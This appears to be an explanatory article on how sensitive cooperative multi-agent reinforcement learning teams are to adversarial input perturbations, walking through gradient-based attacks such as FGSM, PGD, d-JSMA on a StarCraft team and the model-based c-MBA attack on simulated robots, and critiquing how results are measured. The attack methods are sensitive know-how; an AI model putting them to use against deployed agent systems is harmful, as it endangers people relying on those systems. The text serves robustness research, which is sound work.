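# How sensitive multi-agent deep reinforcement learning is to small changes in its inputs

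## Teams of learning agents and what counts as a small change

Multi-agent deep reinforcement learning (MADRL) is a branch of machine learning in which several neural networks learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Each network controls one agent, such as a traffic light, a warehouse robot or a unit in a video game. Many papers call it MARL, or c-MARL when the agents cooperate. At every time step, an agent receives an observation, which is a list of numbers from sensors, a simulator or other agents' messages. Its policy, the function learned in training, turns those numbers into an action. A perturbation changes the numbers without changing the environment itself, and the agent that receives the altered numbers is the victim agent. A team is robust to the extent that it maintains its rewards during the perturbation.

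Engineers have applied cooperative teams to traffic signals, autonomous driving and cellular base stations. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) gave an early reason for caution in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They cut a StarCraft team's win rate from 98.9% to zero by altering one agent's observations. Judging such a result requires some knowledge of how these teams learn and what "small" means for a change to a list of numbers.

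### How a team learns and acts

The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out as follows. The world is in some state s, which the agents do not observe directly. Agent i receives its own observation oᵢ and adds it to hᵢ, its history of past observations and actions. Its local policy πᵢ maps that history to an action aᵢ. All the agents act at once, and three functions govern what happens next:

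- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the joint action a moves the world from state s to state s′.
- O(a, s′, o) is the probability that the agents then receive the joint observation o.
- R(s, a) is the reward, a single number that the whole team shares.

The team return is the sum of these rewards over an episode. The goal of training is to find the set of local policies with the highest expected return, often with a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight.

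Two features of the model affect how a perturbation spreads. The agents share a single reward, so one agent's mistake hurts the whole team. Also, because a policy depends on a history, most implementations give each agent a recurrent network, whose internal state carries information from one step to the next. A false observation can therefore keep influencing actions after the observations have returned to normal. Finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete, which means it takes roughly doubly exponential time in the worst case, so trained teams only approximate that policy and have faults even without perturbations.

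Most current methods train the team centrally but run each agent separately. During training, an algorithm may use information that the agents will lack later, including the true state, the other agents' policies and an estimate of the joint value. After training, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, remarks that nobody has formally defined this arrangement, though it is the most common one, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) also calls it the dominant coordination model. This matters for sensitivity because the central component, which had the full information, is gone after training, so a victim agent has nothing to check its inputs against unless the designers add some cross-check.

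Three algorithms recur throughout the experiments. In QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, each agent's network outputs a value Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) for every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. During training, a mixing network combines the agents' values into one estimate for the team. Its weights cannot be negative, so when each agent takes its highest-valued action, the resulting joint action also has the highest team estimate. Amato notes that the agents no longer need the mixing network after training.

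MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient; Lowe et al., 2017) gives each agent an actor and a critic. The actor maps the agent's own observation to one definite action, usually a continuous quantity such as a force. The critic, used only in training, estimates the value of that action from all the agents' observations and actions, and its gradient gives the direction in which to adjust the actor.

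MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation; Yu and colleagues, 2022) also pairs separate actors with a central critic, but the critic typically estimates the value of the overall situation, and the actors output probabilities over actions. A clipping rule keeps each update from moving the policy too far.

A QMIX agent's action stays the same until a perturbation changes which value is highest. A MADDPG agent's continuous action changes with its inputs, and a MAPPO agent's action probabilities shift even when its most likely action stays the same.

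Researchers mostly run their tests in simulators, of which five come up often:

- In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), each agent commands one unit in a small battle and observes only what lies within that unit's sight range.
- In the particle environments, discs on a plane cover landmarks, chase one another or exchange messages.
- In multi-agent MuJoCo, several agents each control some of the joints of one simulated robot body.
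- In level-based foraging, agents on a grid collect food, and must combine their levels to lift an item that is too much for one of them.
- In the robot warehouse, robots on a grid carry requested shelves to a delivery point and earn a reward only on delivery.

### Measuring the size of a change

Write the perturbation as a list δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ), with one entry for each of the n numbers in the observation. A norm condenses that list into a single size:

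- L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|
- L1: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|
- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²)

The perturbation budget, ε, is the size of the largest change a test allows. Most papers state it in the L-infinity norm, so every input value can change by up to ε at the same time.

The same figure means different things under different norms. Lin and colleagues reported an average L1 change of 8.3 to an observation of 96 numbers, each between −1 and 1. A change of that size could shift every number by just under 0.09, about 4% of the range, or move four numbers from one end of their range to the other. Their main method altered inputs in pairs, beginning with the most influential, so the change was probably uneven. An L-infinity budget of 0.05 on the same observation would have limited the L1 change to 96 × 0.05 = 4.8.

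A value of ε also means little without the scale of the inputs. If a distance sensor reads from 0 to 100 metres and the designers feed the reading to the network in metres, ε = 0.05 is an error of five centimetres. If they first rescale the reading to run from −1 to 1, as is common, the same ε is an error of two and a half metres. Many observations also contain flags that are either 0 or 1, such as whether an enemy is within range. An ordinary fault would flip a flag, not move it by 0.05. Applying the same ε to distances and flags therefore includes changes that no sensor could produce and leaves out some that a broken one would. Two papers that both report ε = 0.05 may have tested very different changes, and comparing them requires the input ranges, the number of inputs altered and the share of time steps affected.

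Researchers keep changes to images small so that a person would not notice them. *SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), a survey of attacks on learning agents and defences against them, points out that people may be unable to read the messages that trained agents exchange. The usual limits on size may then not apply, and an attacker could replace a whole message.

### Finding a harmful direction

A budget fixes how far the numbers may move. How much harm results depends largely on the direction, and the standard way to find a bad one is to use the network's own gradient. Let a₀ be the action that the agent would take on the true observation o, and let J(o, a₀) be a loss that grows as that action becomes less likely. A common choice for an agent with action values Q is

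J(o, a₀) = −log( exp Q(o, a₀) / Σₐ exp Q(o, a) ).

For a small δ the loss changes by roughly g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ, where gᵢ is the derivative of J with respect to the i-th input. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, each term is largest when δᵢ equals ε with the sign of gᵢ. That gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed for image classifiers in 2015:

o′ = o + ε · sign(∇ₒ J(o, a₀)).

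The loss rises by about ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). Under an L2 budget, the best step is instead the gradient scaled to length ε.

FGSM takes one step and relies on the gradient at the starting point. Networks are curved, and the gradient at o may be a poor guide even a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

o⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Clip( o⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₒ J(o⁽ᵏ⁾, a₀)) ).

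Clip moves any number outside the budget to the nearest value between oᵢ − ε and oᵢ + ε. The search often starts from a random point inside the budget. Both methods are white-box, meaning they use the agent's network weights, while a black-box test does not. Both look for the worst-case perturbation, the one that does the most harm within the budget, but neither is guaranteed to find it. A harmful change may still exist if PGD finds none, and only a formal guarantee can rule one out.

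The direction of a small change matters because its effects across many inputs can add up. Suppose an agent has 96 inputs, and the gap between the values of its best and second-best actions is a linear function of them, with every weight either +0.05 or −0.05. The gap is currently 0.1, and each input can change by at most ε = 0.05. An attacker who knows the weights lowers each input with a positive weight by 0.05 and raises each input with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change reduces the gap by 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so together they reduce it by 96 × 0.0025 = 0.24. The gap falls from 0.1 to −0.14, and the agent takes the other action.

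If the signs are random, the contributions are still 0.0025 each, but they mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of 0.0025 × √96, or about 0.024. The gap of 0.1 is four standard deviations, so fewer than one random draw in 10,000 would close it. The attacker needs an ε of only 0.021 to reach the switching point, whereas with random signs ε must be about 0.2 for even a one-standard-deviation shift to reach it.

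The aligned shift is √n times the random shift, or about 10 times here. For the usual input of an Atari-playing network, four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, n is 28,224 and the ratio would be 168. An attacker therefore has less leverage with the short observations of many agent teams than with images. Lin and colleagues list low-dimensional input as one of the obstacles they had to overcome.

Many real errors are neither aligned nor random. For example, a miscalibrated sensor array may add the same offset to every reading. If 70 of the 96 weights share a sign, a uniform offset of 0.05 can move the gap by 44 × 0.0025 = 0.11, which is just enough to change the action. Tests that add independent noise to each input provide little information about such errors.

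### What single agents had already shown

Researchers studied single agents first. In 2017, Huang and colleagues, and separately Kos and Song, found that FGSM perturbations to the input sharply reduced the scores of agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. Researchers later studied how common harmful directions of perturbation are.

Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs*, compared optimised perturbations with Gaussian noise of the same L2 size in six Atari games. She measured harm on a scale from 0, the agent's normal score, to 1, its score when it takes the worst action in every state. The harm from noise was between 0.03 and 0.08. She recomputed the optimised perturbations for each state with the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for the smallest change that alters the action. Their harm ranged from 0.33 to 1 in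 five of the games, but in the sixth, James Bond, they did no more damage than noise. She had chosen the size so that noise would do little, so the main finding is the difference in harm at equal size rather than the low figures for noise, which are partly by design. A direction that she computed in one random state of Pong also ruined the whole of a different episode, which suggests that an attacker may not need fresh calculations at every step.

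Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, argues that small changes can be dangerous even without a clever adversary. She applied slight changes in brightness, blur, rotation and position to Atari frames without using any information about the policy. In the game BankHeist, a rotation of 1.4 degrees lowered the agent's performance by 0.997 on the same kind of scale, compared with 0.982 for the optimised perturbation. In her view, sensitive directions are abundant. This is consistent with Gaussian noise being harmless, because a rotation or brightness shift alters many pixels in a coordinated way, so the effects need not cancel.

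Her results also cast doubt on norms as a measure of how small a change is, because a slight rotation can change some pixels a great deal without a person noticing. It is less clear how far this applies to teams of agents. A list of distances and health points has no obvious equivalent of a rotation, though its values can all be shifted by the same amount or arrive late.

### Where a change can enter

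A team offers more points of entry than a single agent does. Standen and colleagues reviewed 57 papers for their survey, a later version of which appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025, and sorted attacks on deployed agents by the route they take. They call the routes attack vectors:

| Attack vector | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Observation perturbation | Alters the numbers that reach an agent, through its sensors or its surroundings |
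| Communication perturbation | Intercepts a message between agents and changes it |
| Malicious communications | Sends new messages of its own |
| Action perturbation | Replaces or distorts the action after the agent has chosen it |
| Natural adversarial examples | Acts within the environment so that the agent meets situations it handles badly |

In practice, a message often arrives as part of the observation, so the same gradient methods work on both. Standen and colleagues think messages may be the easier target, since intercepting network traffic is an established technique, while altering a sensor's output requires access to the sensor or its surroundings. However, a forged message from an outsider may be easier to defend against than an altered message from a trusted teammate.

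The last row includes adversarial policies. Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against a fixed agent in simulated physical contests, and the opponent learned movements that made the agent lose. It did this without tampering with the agent's observations, which were all accurate.

Something similar happens by accident in a team. When a perturbed observation makes the victim agent act differently, its action changes the environment, and its teammates receive accurate observations of a situation they may never have encountered in training.

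A Dec-POMDP does not model an attacker, because all its agents share one reward, so researchers extend it. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) adds a function that alters the messages reaching one victim, an L2 limit on the alteration, and rules for choosing the victim, the messages and the time steps. These details matter because an attack on one message at one time step can have the same ε as an attack on every input at every step.

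### Why a changed action need not lower the team return

FGSM and PGD, in the form given above, push an agent away from the action it would have taken, which is a different aim from making the team fail. An agent often has several good actions, unlike an image classifier, which has one correct label for each image. The agent may go round an obstacle on either side, or attack either of two equally weakened enemies. Standen and colleagues give this as the reason an attack can change actions and still do little damage. Korkmaz found the same problem with single agents, and therefore defined a sensitive direction by the loss of reward it causes rather than by the actions it changes.

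In a team, an agent's action values are an unreliable guide to how much the team loses when that agent picks a different action. For a single agent with accurate values, a narrow gap between two actions means that swapping them reduces the expected return only slightly. But Amato points out that in value decomposition networks, the simpler predecessor of QMIX, the individual values are not estimates of any particular expected return, because training constrains only their sum. The team may therefore lose a lot when the gap in one agent's values is narrow, for example if three units must fire at the same target and one of them turns away, or lose little when the gap is wide, because the other agents make up for the error.

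Trained teams are imperfect, which adds to the uncertainty. Standen and colleagues designed their attack on the assumption that the agents' value estimates were accurate, so steering a victim towards its lowest-valued action should lower the team's reward most. Some teams collected more reward under attack than without it, so the researchers concluded that the assumption was wrong.

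## Experiments with full access to the trained agents

A wrong action may do a team little harm, so an attacker has to work out which of the victim agent's actions would hurt most, and then find a small change to its observation that brings that action about. Two early experiments used the agents' network weights to do both. In 2020, Lin and colleagues attacked a StarCraft team whose agents choose from a short list of actions. In *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (2022), Pham, Nguyen and colleagues attacked simulated robots, whose actions are continuous forces. Other groups have since published better ways to choose the victim, the message and the moment. The two early experiments still matter because their headline figures mix how sensitive an agent is to its inputs with how much the team depends on that agent.

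### The StarCraft team

Lin and colleagues attacked a QMIX team on a SMAC map called 2s3z. Each side has two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight up close. The learned agents control one side, and the game's scripts control the other. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark and classed this map as easy. QMIX won 99% of its games there, and a simple script that sends the whole team at the nearest enemy won 90%.

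The team earns one point for each hit point of damage, 10 points for each kill and 200 points for winning. The software then rescales these points so that a perfect game gives a team return of about 20.

The victim's network had 96 inputs. The default settings of the SMAC software, and of the training code that its authors released with it, give exactly that number on 2s3z:

| What the inputs describe | Continuous numbers | Flags (0 or 1) |
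|---|---|---|
| Directions in which the unit can move | 0 | 4 |
| Five enemies: distance, relative x and y, health, shield; whether the unit can attack them; type | 25 | 15 |
| Four teammates: distance, relative x and y, health, shield; whether they are visible; type | 20 | 12 |
| The unit itself: health, shield; type | 2 | 2 |
| The unit's previous action | 0 | 11 |
| The unit's identity within the team | 0 | 5 |
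| Total | 47 | 49 |

The identity flags are included because all five agents share one network, as Samvelyan and colleagues explain. Without them, the network could not determine which unit it was controlling.

### From the team's loss to a target action

Lin and colleagues started from a regularised objective, which weighs the damage to the team against the size of the change. An objective of this kind has the form

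minimise Σₜ rₜ + λ Σₜ ‖δₜ‖,

where rₜ is the team's reward at time step t and δₜ is the perturbation at that step. The number λ sets a price on size, so a larger change is worth making only if it does enough extra damage. A fixed budget ε works differently, because any change within the budget is free.

Gradient methods cannot minimise this sum directly, because a slight change to a QMIX agent's observation either leaves its action unchanged or switches it to a different one. The game engine then computes the result using rules that have no usable derivative. The attacker also has no ready estimate of how much a given mistake will harm the team by the end of the game.

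The researchers therefore split the attack into two parts. First, they used reinforcement learning to train a new policy network, the adversary, to find the victim actions that would make the total team reward as low as possible. Because the adversary learned from whole games, it could discover mistakes that harm the team only later, such as leaving the group before the fighting starts. This training requires many practice games in which the attacker controls the victim's actions.

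In the second step, the victim's own network chooses its actions again, and at each time step the adversary picks a target action a\*. The attacker searches for a change to the observation that makes the network give a\* the highest value. The attacker needs the network weights for this search. To compute the right derivatives, it also needs the 64 numbers that a standard QMIX agent's recurrent layer carries over from the previous step.

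To find the change, Lin and colleagues used a method that they call d-JSMA. It adapts the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which Papernot and colleagues published for image classifiers in 2016. The original method considers inputs two at a time. For inputs p and q it computes

α = ∂Q(a\*)/∂oₚ + ∂Q(a\*)/∂o_q

β = Σ ( ∂Q(a)/∂oₚ + ∂Q(a)/∂o_q ), summed over every action a other than a\*.

Raising both inputs in a pair helps if α is positive and β is negative, because the target action then gains value while the others lose value overall. The method picks the pair with the largest −αβ, changes both inputs, recomputes the derivatives and repeats until the target action has the highest value or the attack reaches its limit on the number of changes. The signs are reversed for lowering inputs. The method uses pairs because few single inputs meet both conditions, while two inputs can offset each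 other's side effects. With 96 inputs there are only 4,560 pairs to compare, whereas the 28,224 inputs of an Atari-playing network would give nearly 400 million.

Concentrating the change on a few inputs is more effective when its size is measured as the sum of the changes to all inputs. Suppose the attacker can change the inputs by a total of B, and gᵢ is the effect per unit change in input i on the gap between the target action and the alternatives. Spreading B evenly closes the gap by about B times the average |gᵢ|, while putting all of B on the input with the largest |gᵢ| closes it by B times that largest value. Each input has a limited range, so in practice the attacker changes that input as far as possible, then moves on to the one with the next largest |gᵢ|.

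Plain FGSM gave weak results against this team, partly because the observation is so short and partly because the attack's goal is stricter than usual. A living unit on 2s3z has up to ten actions, and the attack has to make it choose one particular action. Ordinary FGSM succeeds if the unit switches from its original choice to any other action.

### Results of the StarCraft attack

To learn how much damage the victim could do at all, Lin and colleagues compared ways of choosing its actions:

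| How the victim chooses its actions | Games the team won |
|---|---|
| Its trained policy | 99.80% |
| At random | 3.4% |
| The action to which its own network gives the lowest value | 1.0% |
| The action that the learned adversary picks | 0% |

The full attack, which leaves the victim's network in control and alters only its observations, also reduced the win rate to zero. The team return fell from 20 to about 9.4, and the average L1 norm of the change to the observations was 8.33.

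The win rate without an attack is 98.9% in the abstract and 99.80% in the table, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusions. The researchers played 500 games in some tests and 100 in others. 99.80% is 499 wins out of 500, but 98.9% isn't a whole number of wins in either 500 or 100 games, so it presumably comes from a different set of games.

The gap between the last two rows is less reliable, because 1.0% of 500 games is only five wins. If the two methods were equally harmful, all five wins would still occur under the lowest-value method one time in 32. The win rates are therefore only weak evidence that the learned adversary picks more harmful actions than the lowest-value method, which relies on the victim's own values. On other tasks, however, Standen and colleagues found that such values were a poor guide to which actions are harmful.

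The team under attack lost every game, but its return of 9.4 implies that it still inflicted about 60% of the damage needed to win, leaving aside shields that regenerate. The five enemy units have a total of 770 points of health and shield, since a Stalker has 80 of each and a Zealot has 100 of health and 50 of shield. Adding 50 points for five kills and 200 for the win gives 1,020 points for a perfect game. A return of 9.4 corresponds to 479 of those points.

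### Sensitivity to inputs and dependence on one member

The team won only 3.4% of its games with the random victim, even though that victim received accurate observations and nobody steered it towards harmful actions. Random behaviour by one unit therefore accounts for 96.4 of the 99.8 percentage points by which the full attack reduced the win rate. A perturbation that only made the victim's actions random would have reduced the win rate almost as much as one that controlled them exactly.

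Two separate properties produce the final figure. One is sensitivity to inputs, or how far a change of a given size can control what the victim does. The other is the team's dependence on that member, or how much it loses when the member acts badly for any reason. If R₀ is the normal return, R_bad the return when the victim takes the worst actions that anyone can find, and R(ε) the return under perturbation, then

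- dependence = R₀ − R_bad
- share of the possible harm that the perturbation achieves = (R₀ − R(ε)) / (R₀ − R_bad).

The first line does not involve the victim's observations. The second comes closer to measuring sensitivity but is still imperfect on 2s3z. Measured by win rate, a perturbation that made the victim act randomly would score 0.97 out of 1.

A more direct measure of sensitivity is how often the perturbed victim takes the target action, compared with how often it would take that action anyway. Running the same team with an idle victim would also help separate the effect of losing a fighter from the harm that a misbehaving one does. Engineers need to know whether the problem is sensitivity to perturbations or dependence on one member, because the remedies differ. A network that is harder to steer reduces sensitivity, while spare units or teammates that can take over reduce dependence,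 whatever makes the member fail.

There is good reason to expect strong dependence on this map, because the two sides are equal and a team with one useless member fights four against five. Samvelyan and colleagues also trained teams for battles in which the team was one unit short. With five marines against six, QMIX won 70% of the games, and the script that attacks the nearest enemy won none. With ten against eleven, QMIX won 97%. The missing unit mattered much less in the larger team, but these agents had trained for the disadvantage, whereas the 2s3z team had trained with all five members doing their jobs.

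Some of the drop to 3.4% may come from a lack of variety in the teammates' training rather than from the loss of one fighter. SMAC battles begin with the same units in the same positions every time. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) trained MAPPO teams whose agents received only the time step and their own identity, and on 2s3z these teams did as well as teams with full observations. An agent can win there by replaying a fixed sequence of actions, so the team needs to know how to act only along one typical course of the battle. When a victim wanders off, its four teammates enter situations that they have seldom or never met.

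The same experiment helps explain the perturbation result. The task did not require the victim to use most of its 96 inputs, but the trained network relied on them anyway, and the attacker could exploit that reliance. Ellis and colleagues also found that they could predict QMIX's estimate of the team's value from the time step alone, with an error of 5–10% of the mean for most of an episode. An error of that size is easily enough to change which of two similar actions ranks first, so the agents' choices can still depend on what they observe.

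This evidence is too weak to justify carrying a defence from 2s3z to other tasks. An agent that ignored its sensors whenever they looked suspicious could do well on this map and fail where the situation changes between episodes. Ellis and colleagues built a second version of the benchmark, with random units and starting positions, in which a fixed sequence of actions no longer works. Repeating the attack on that version would show how much of the collapse is due to the map.

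### How large the change was

If the L1 change were spread evenly over the observation, each input would change by 0.087. According to *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the software divides distances in the game by the sight range of 9, so an error of 0.087 is a distance of about 0.8. Most people would call that small, given that units can shoot at anything within a distance of 6.

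But the saliency method concentrates the change in a few inputs. If it had altered ten inputs at one time step, each would have moved by 0.83 on average, so the largest single change would be at least 0.83, well above the budgets of 0.05 or 0.1 that many later tests allow. For a relative position, a change of 0.83 is an error of 7.5 game units, more than the whole shooting range. The attack is small in that it leaves most inputs unchanged, so the average change per input is misleading.

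### Observations that the game cannot produce

Many of the 96 inputs are tied to one another. The relative x and y of an enemy determine its distance, so the three numbers must satisfy

distance² = x² + y².

An enemy 5.4 game units due east of the victim has a distance of 0.6, a relative x of 0.6 and a relative y of 0. If an attacker changes only the relative x, raising it to 0.9, the three values no longer match any position on the map. The flag that permits an attack must also agree with the distance, because it depends on whether the enemy is within shooting range. *Intrinsic Action Tendency Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how all entries for units out of sight are set to 0, so an enemy with zeros for distance and position but half its health does not occur.

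The flags raise another difficulty, because a unit is either a Stalker or a Zealot, and a type flag of 0.3 means neither. The agent's own software, not a sensor, fills in the 16 inputs for the unit's previous action and its identity. Changing the identity flags gives the shared network input that identifies a different unit from the one it is controlling.

Lin and colleagues partly addressed this problem with a check that altered only the continuous features. This keeps the flags at valid values, but the altered distances may not match the positions or the flags.

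How much this matters depends on the threat. An intruder inside an agent's software can write any numbers there, possible or not, so the attack is a fair model of that case unless the software checks its inputs. A few lines of code could compare each distance with the two coordinates and reject observations that do not match. With a faulty or deceived sensor, if the software calculates all three numbers from one reading, an error in that reading changes them together. Such errors can change the observation in far fewer directions than the attack could search, and it is unclear from the zero win rate whether any of those directions is harmful.

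### An attack through a learned model

The StarCraft attack requires training a new adversary over many games for each victim. Pham and colleagues replaced the adversary with a model of the environment. They tested their method, c-MBA (model-based attack on cooperative MARL), on teams trained with MADDPG.

The model is a neural network f that predicts the next state from the current state and all the agents' actions. The researchers trained it on one million transitions, recorded using both the trained team and a policy that acts at random. The random policy added situations that the trained team seldom visits. Training reduced the squared difference between the predicted and actual next states.

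The attacker also needs a state to aim for. In the first version of the attack, the researchers chose one from their knowledge of each robot. They set the body height to zero for a walking robot, whose episode ends when it falls, and the speed to zero for robots that earn rewards by moving. The second version finds the transition with the lowest reward in the recorded data and aims for the state that followed it. This version did at least as well as the first on the robots, and it also works where nobody knows what failure looks like.

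At each time step, the attack solves the following problem, in which sₜ is the list of all the agents' observations and Δsⁱ is the change to agent i's part:

minimise d( f(sₜ, aₜ), s_fail )

with

- aₜⁱ = πⁱ(sₜⁱ + Δsⁱ) for each victim and aₜⁱ = πⁱ(sₜⁱ) for everyone else
- ‖Δsⁱ‖ ≤ ε for each victim
- every altered number still inside its permitted range.

Here d measures the distance between the predicted next state and the failure state. The attacker starts from a random perturbation at the edge of the budget and improves it with PGD. In each round, the attacker computes the victims' actions from the altered observations, passes all the actions through f, measures the distance and uses its gradient to update the perturbation. This works because a MADDPG action changes smoothly with its inputs and f is a neural network. The distance is therefore differentiable with respect to the observations,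 which was not the case in the StarCraft attack.

The problem covers only the next step, so the attack cannot select for perturbations that have no immediate effect but topple the robot ten steps later. The StarCraft adversary can learn to cause such delayed harm because its reward covers the whole game. However, the model can be trained on transitions from ordinary and random behaviour alone, and the attacker does not have to learn a harmful policy by trial and error.

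### Comparing the harm with random noise

Pham and colleagues compared c-MBA with uniform noise, Gaussian noise and an adaptation of the StarCraft attack. For the adaptation, they trained an adversary for one million time steps and used an iterative form of FGSM to push the victim towards the adversary's chosen actions.

One test robot, Ant, has four legs, and each agent controls the two joints of one leg. With ε = 0.05 in the L-infinity norm and one leg as the victim, c-MBA caused a drop in team reward 66% larger than that from the adapted StarCraft attack, 503% larger than that from Gaussian noise and 806% larger than that from uniform noise. These percentages compare the drops in reward, not the rewards themselves, so the drop from c-MBA was 9.06 times as large as the drop from uniform noise.

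It is easier to see what the figures mean if the harm from c-MBA is set at 100 in each test:

| Perturbation | Ant, one leg, ε = 0.05 | Ant, two legs, ε = 0.025 | HalfCheetah with six agents, L1 budget of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c-MBA | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adapted StarCraft attack | 60 | 60 | 39 |
| Gaussian noise | 17 | 16 | 73 |
| Uniform noise | 11 | 12 | 70 |

HalfCheetah is a two-legged running robot with six joints, and in this version each joint is an agent. The last column uses the largest differences the researchers reported for HalfCheetah, so its typical values for the other perturbations are probably higher.

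Ratios of this kind become large when noise does little harm. Suppose c-MBA lowers a team's reward by 300 points and uniform noise lowers it by 33. The reduction from c-MBA is then about 800% larger. If the team tolerated noise better and lost only 3 points to it, the figure would be 9,900%, even though c-MBA did the same damage. A high percentage can therefore mean that the team copes well with random errors. To judge the danger from c-MBA, a reader needs to know what share of the normal reward is lost, which can't be calculated from the ratio alone.

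The noise was also smaller than the attack. Uniform noise between −ε and ε has a standard deviation of 0.58ε, while an optimised perturbation under an L-infinity budget usually changes many inputs by the full ε. If the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of ε, it was 1.7 times as large as the uniform noise, which may well be why it did 1.5 times the harm on one leg of Ant. A better control was available within c-MBA, whose search begins by moving every input up or down by the full ε at random. Used alone, that starting point would have been full-size noise in a random direction, so any extra harm from c-MBA would have come from the search.

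Size alone cannot explain the ninefold difference in Ant, so direction matters for these policies. This finding may not generalize, because in HalfCheetah the noise did about 70% as much harm as c-MBA and more harm than the adapted StarCraft attack. A targeted attack that does less harm than noise is a weak baseline, at least in that setting, so outperforming it is only modest evidence for c-MBA.

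### Choosing the victim

An attacker can also switch victims within a team from one time step to the next. Pham and colleagues appear to have been the first to let an attack learn which agents to target. Gradient methods cannot directly optimize a choice that jumps between 0 (not a victim) and 1 (victim). The researchers therefore used a small network W to give each agent a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1. Each weight scales the change to that agent's observation.

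At each time step, the attack improves the perturbation and the weights together, so that weight shifts to the agents through which it can bring the predicted state closest to failure. It then keeps the perturbation only for the agents with the largest weights. Running the basic attack again on those agents sometimes increases the damage. This version needs every agent's observation at every step, which an attack on a fixed victim does not.

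With six-agent HalfCheetah and ε = 0.05, the learned choice of victims reduced the reward by 33% more than attacking fixed agents, 80% more than attacking random agents and 35% more than a greedy rule. With two-agent HalfCheetah, it did no better than a random choice, perhaps because there were so few agents to choose from. For Ant, the paper reports a gain of 267%, but describes it once as the advantage over random victims and once as the benefit of the second run, so it is unclear what the figure measures.

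At each step, the greedy rule runs the attack on every possible set of victims and keeps the set whose predicted next state is closest to the failure state. It optimizes the attack's stated objective more thoroughly than the learned choice does, but it harmed the team less. In most cases it also did less damage than attacking the best fixed victim throughout. Getting close to the failure state in one step evidently does not reliably lower the return over an episode. Staying with one victim may do more damage because the errors build up in one leg or joint, whereas a robot can recover from scattered ones.

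### How accurate the model has to be

An attacker may have little data, so Pham and colleagues repeated the attack on one leg of Ant with cruder models. They trained one model on a million samples for 100 passes, a second on the same samples for one pass, and a third on 200,000 samples for one pass. Their squared errors on test data were 0.33, 0.69 and 0.79, compared with 1.241 for an untrained network. The attacks were similarly strong with all three models.

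The third model had removed only about a third of the untrained network's error, so the attack can work with inaccurate predictions as long as the gradient points roughly the right way, for instance by showing which forces slow the robot down. Keeping the environment's exact dynamics secret would therefore offer little protection once an attacker knows the network weights.

However, the comparison does not include an attack that uses an untrained network with random weights. If that attack had worked as well, the model would have contributed nothing, and the damage would have come from pushing the victim's action far in an arbitrary direction. If it had failed, the experiment would have shown how little the model has to learn for the attack to work. The test also covered only one leg of one robot.

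### Agents that share a body

Most of these experiments used multi-agent MuJoCo, where the agents control different parts of the same simulated robot. HalfCheetah has either two agents, one each for the front and rear legs, or six agents, one for each joint. Walker2d has one agent for each of its two legs.

Agents that are physically connected depend very heavily on one another. A leg that pushes at the wrong moment throws the whole body off balance, whereas delivery robots may be able to keep working when one of them stops. In an episode that Pham and colleagues illustrate, attacking one of Ant's four legs flipped it over after 440 time steps and ended the episode. These results resemble those of a single robot with a corrupted sensor feed to one limb, and they are most relevant to machines with separate controllers for connected parts.

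As with the StarCraft team, the main results do not separate how much the reward depends on the victim from how sensitive the victim is to changes in its observation. The researchers compared different perturbations of that observation but did not test a leg that receives accurate observations and acts at random. The results therefore do not show how much of the lost reward any badly behaved leg would have caused.

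The agents did have separate bodies in one environment, a particle task with three agents and five possible actions for each, but the results there were much less dramatic. When Pham and colleagues attacked two of the three agents, c-MBA did only slightly more harm than random noise. It was clearly stronger only when they attacked all three, which left no teammate unaffected. The adapted StarCraft attack had little success on this task because its adversary never learned to lower the team reward effectively, even though it controlled an agent's actions directly. The adversary may have trained badly, or the team may not have depended much on any one member, in which case even complete control over one agent's observations would have done limited damage.

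## Experiments on which agent, message and moment matter most

Lin and colleagues perturbed the same StarCraft unit throughout every game. Pham and colleagues mostly perturbed the same legs or joints of a robot, though one version of their attack learned to switch between targets. If a team depends on a few agents at a few moments, testing an arbitrary agent can make a fragile team look robust. In later experiments, researchers therefore searched for the agents, messages and time steps where a small change does the most harm.

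### Choosing units in StarCraft

Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced RTCA, an attack that picks new victims at every time step. They call the agents whose actions affect the team most at a given step its critical agents. If the attacker may perturb M agents, RTCA looks for the M agents, and one action for each, that minimise

Q̃(s, a_victims, a_others).

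Q̃ estimates the team's future reward in state s, and a_others are the actions that the remaining agents take anyway. The search uses differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate answers by combining them:

1. Draw 400 candidates at random. With one victim, a candidate consists of an agent's number and an action's number. With two victims, it consists of two such pairs.
2. For each candidate, take three others, D₁, D₂ and D₃, and compute D₁ + 0.5(D₂ − D₃).
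3. Mix the entries of the result with those of the original candidate.
4. Keep whichever of the two gives the lower Q̃.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then use the best candidate.

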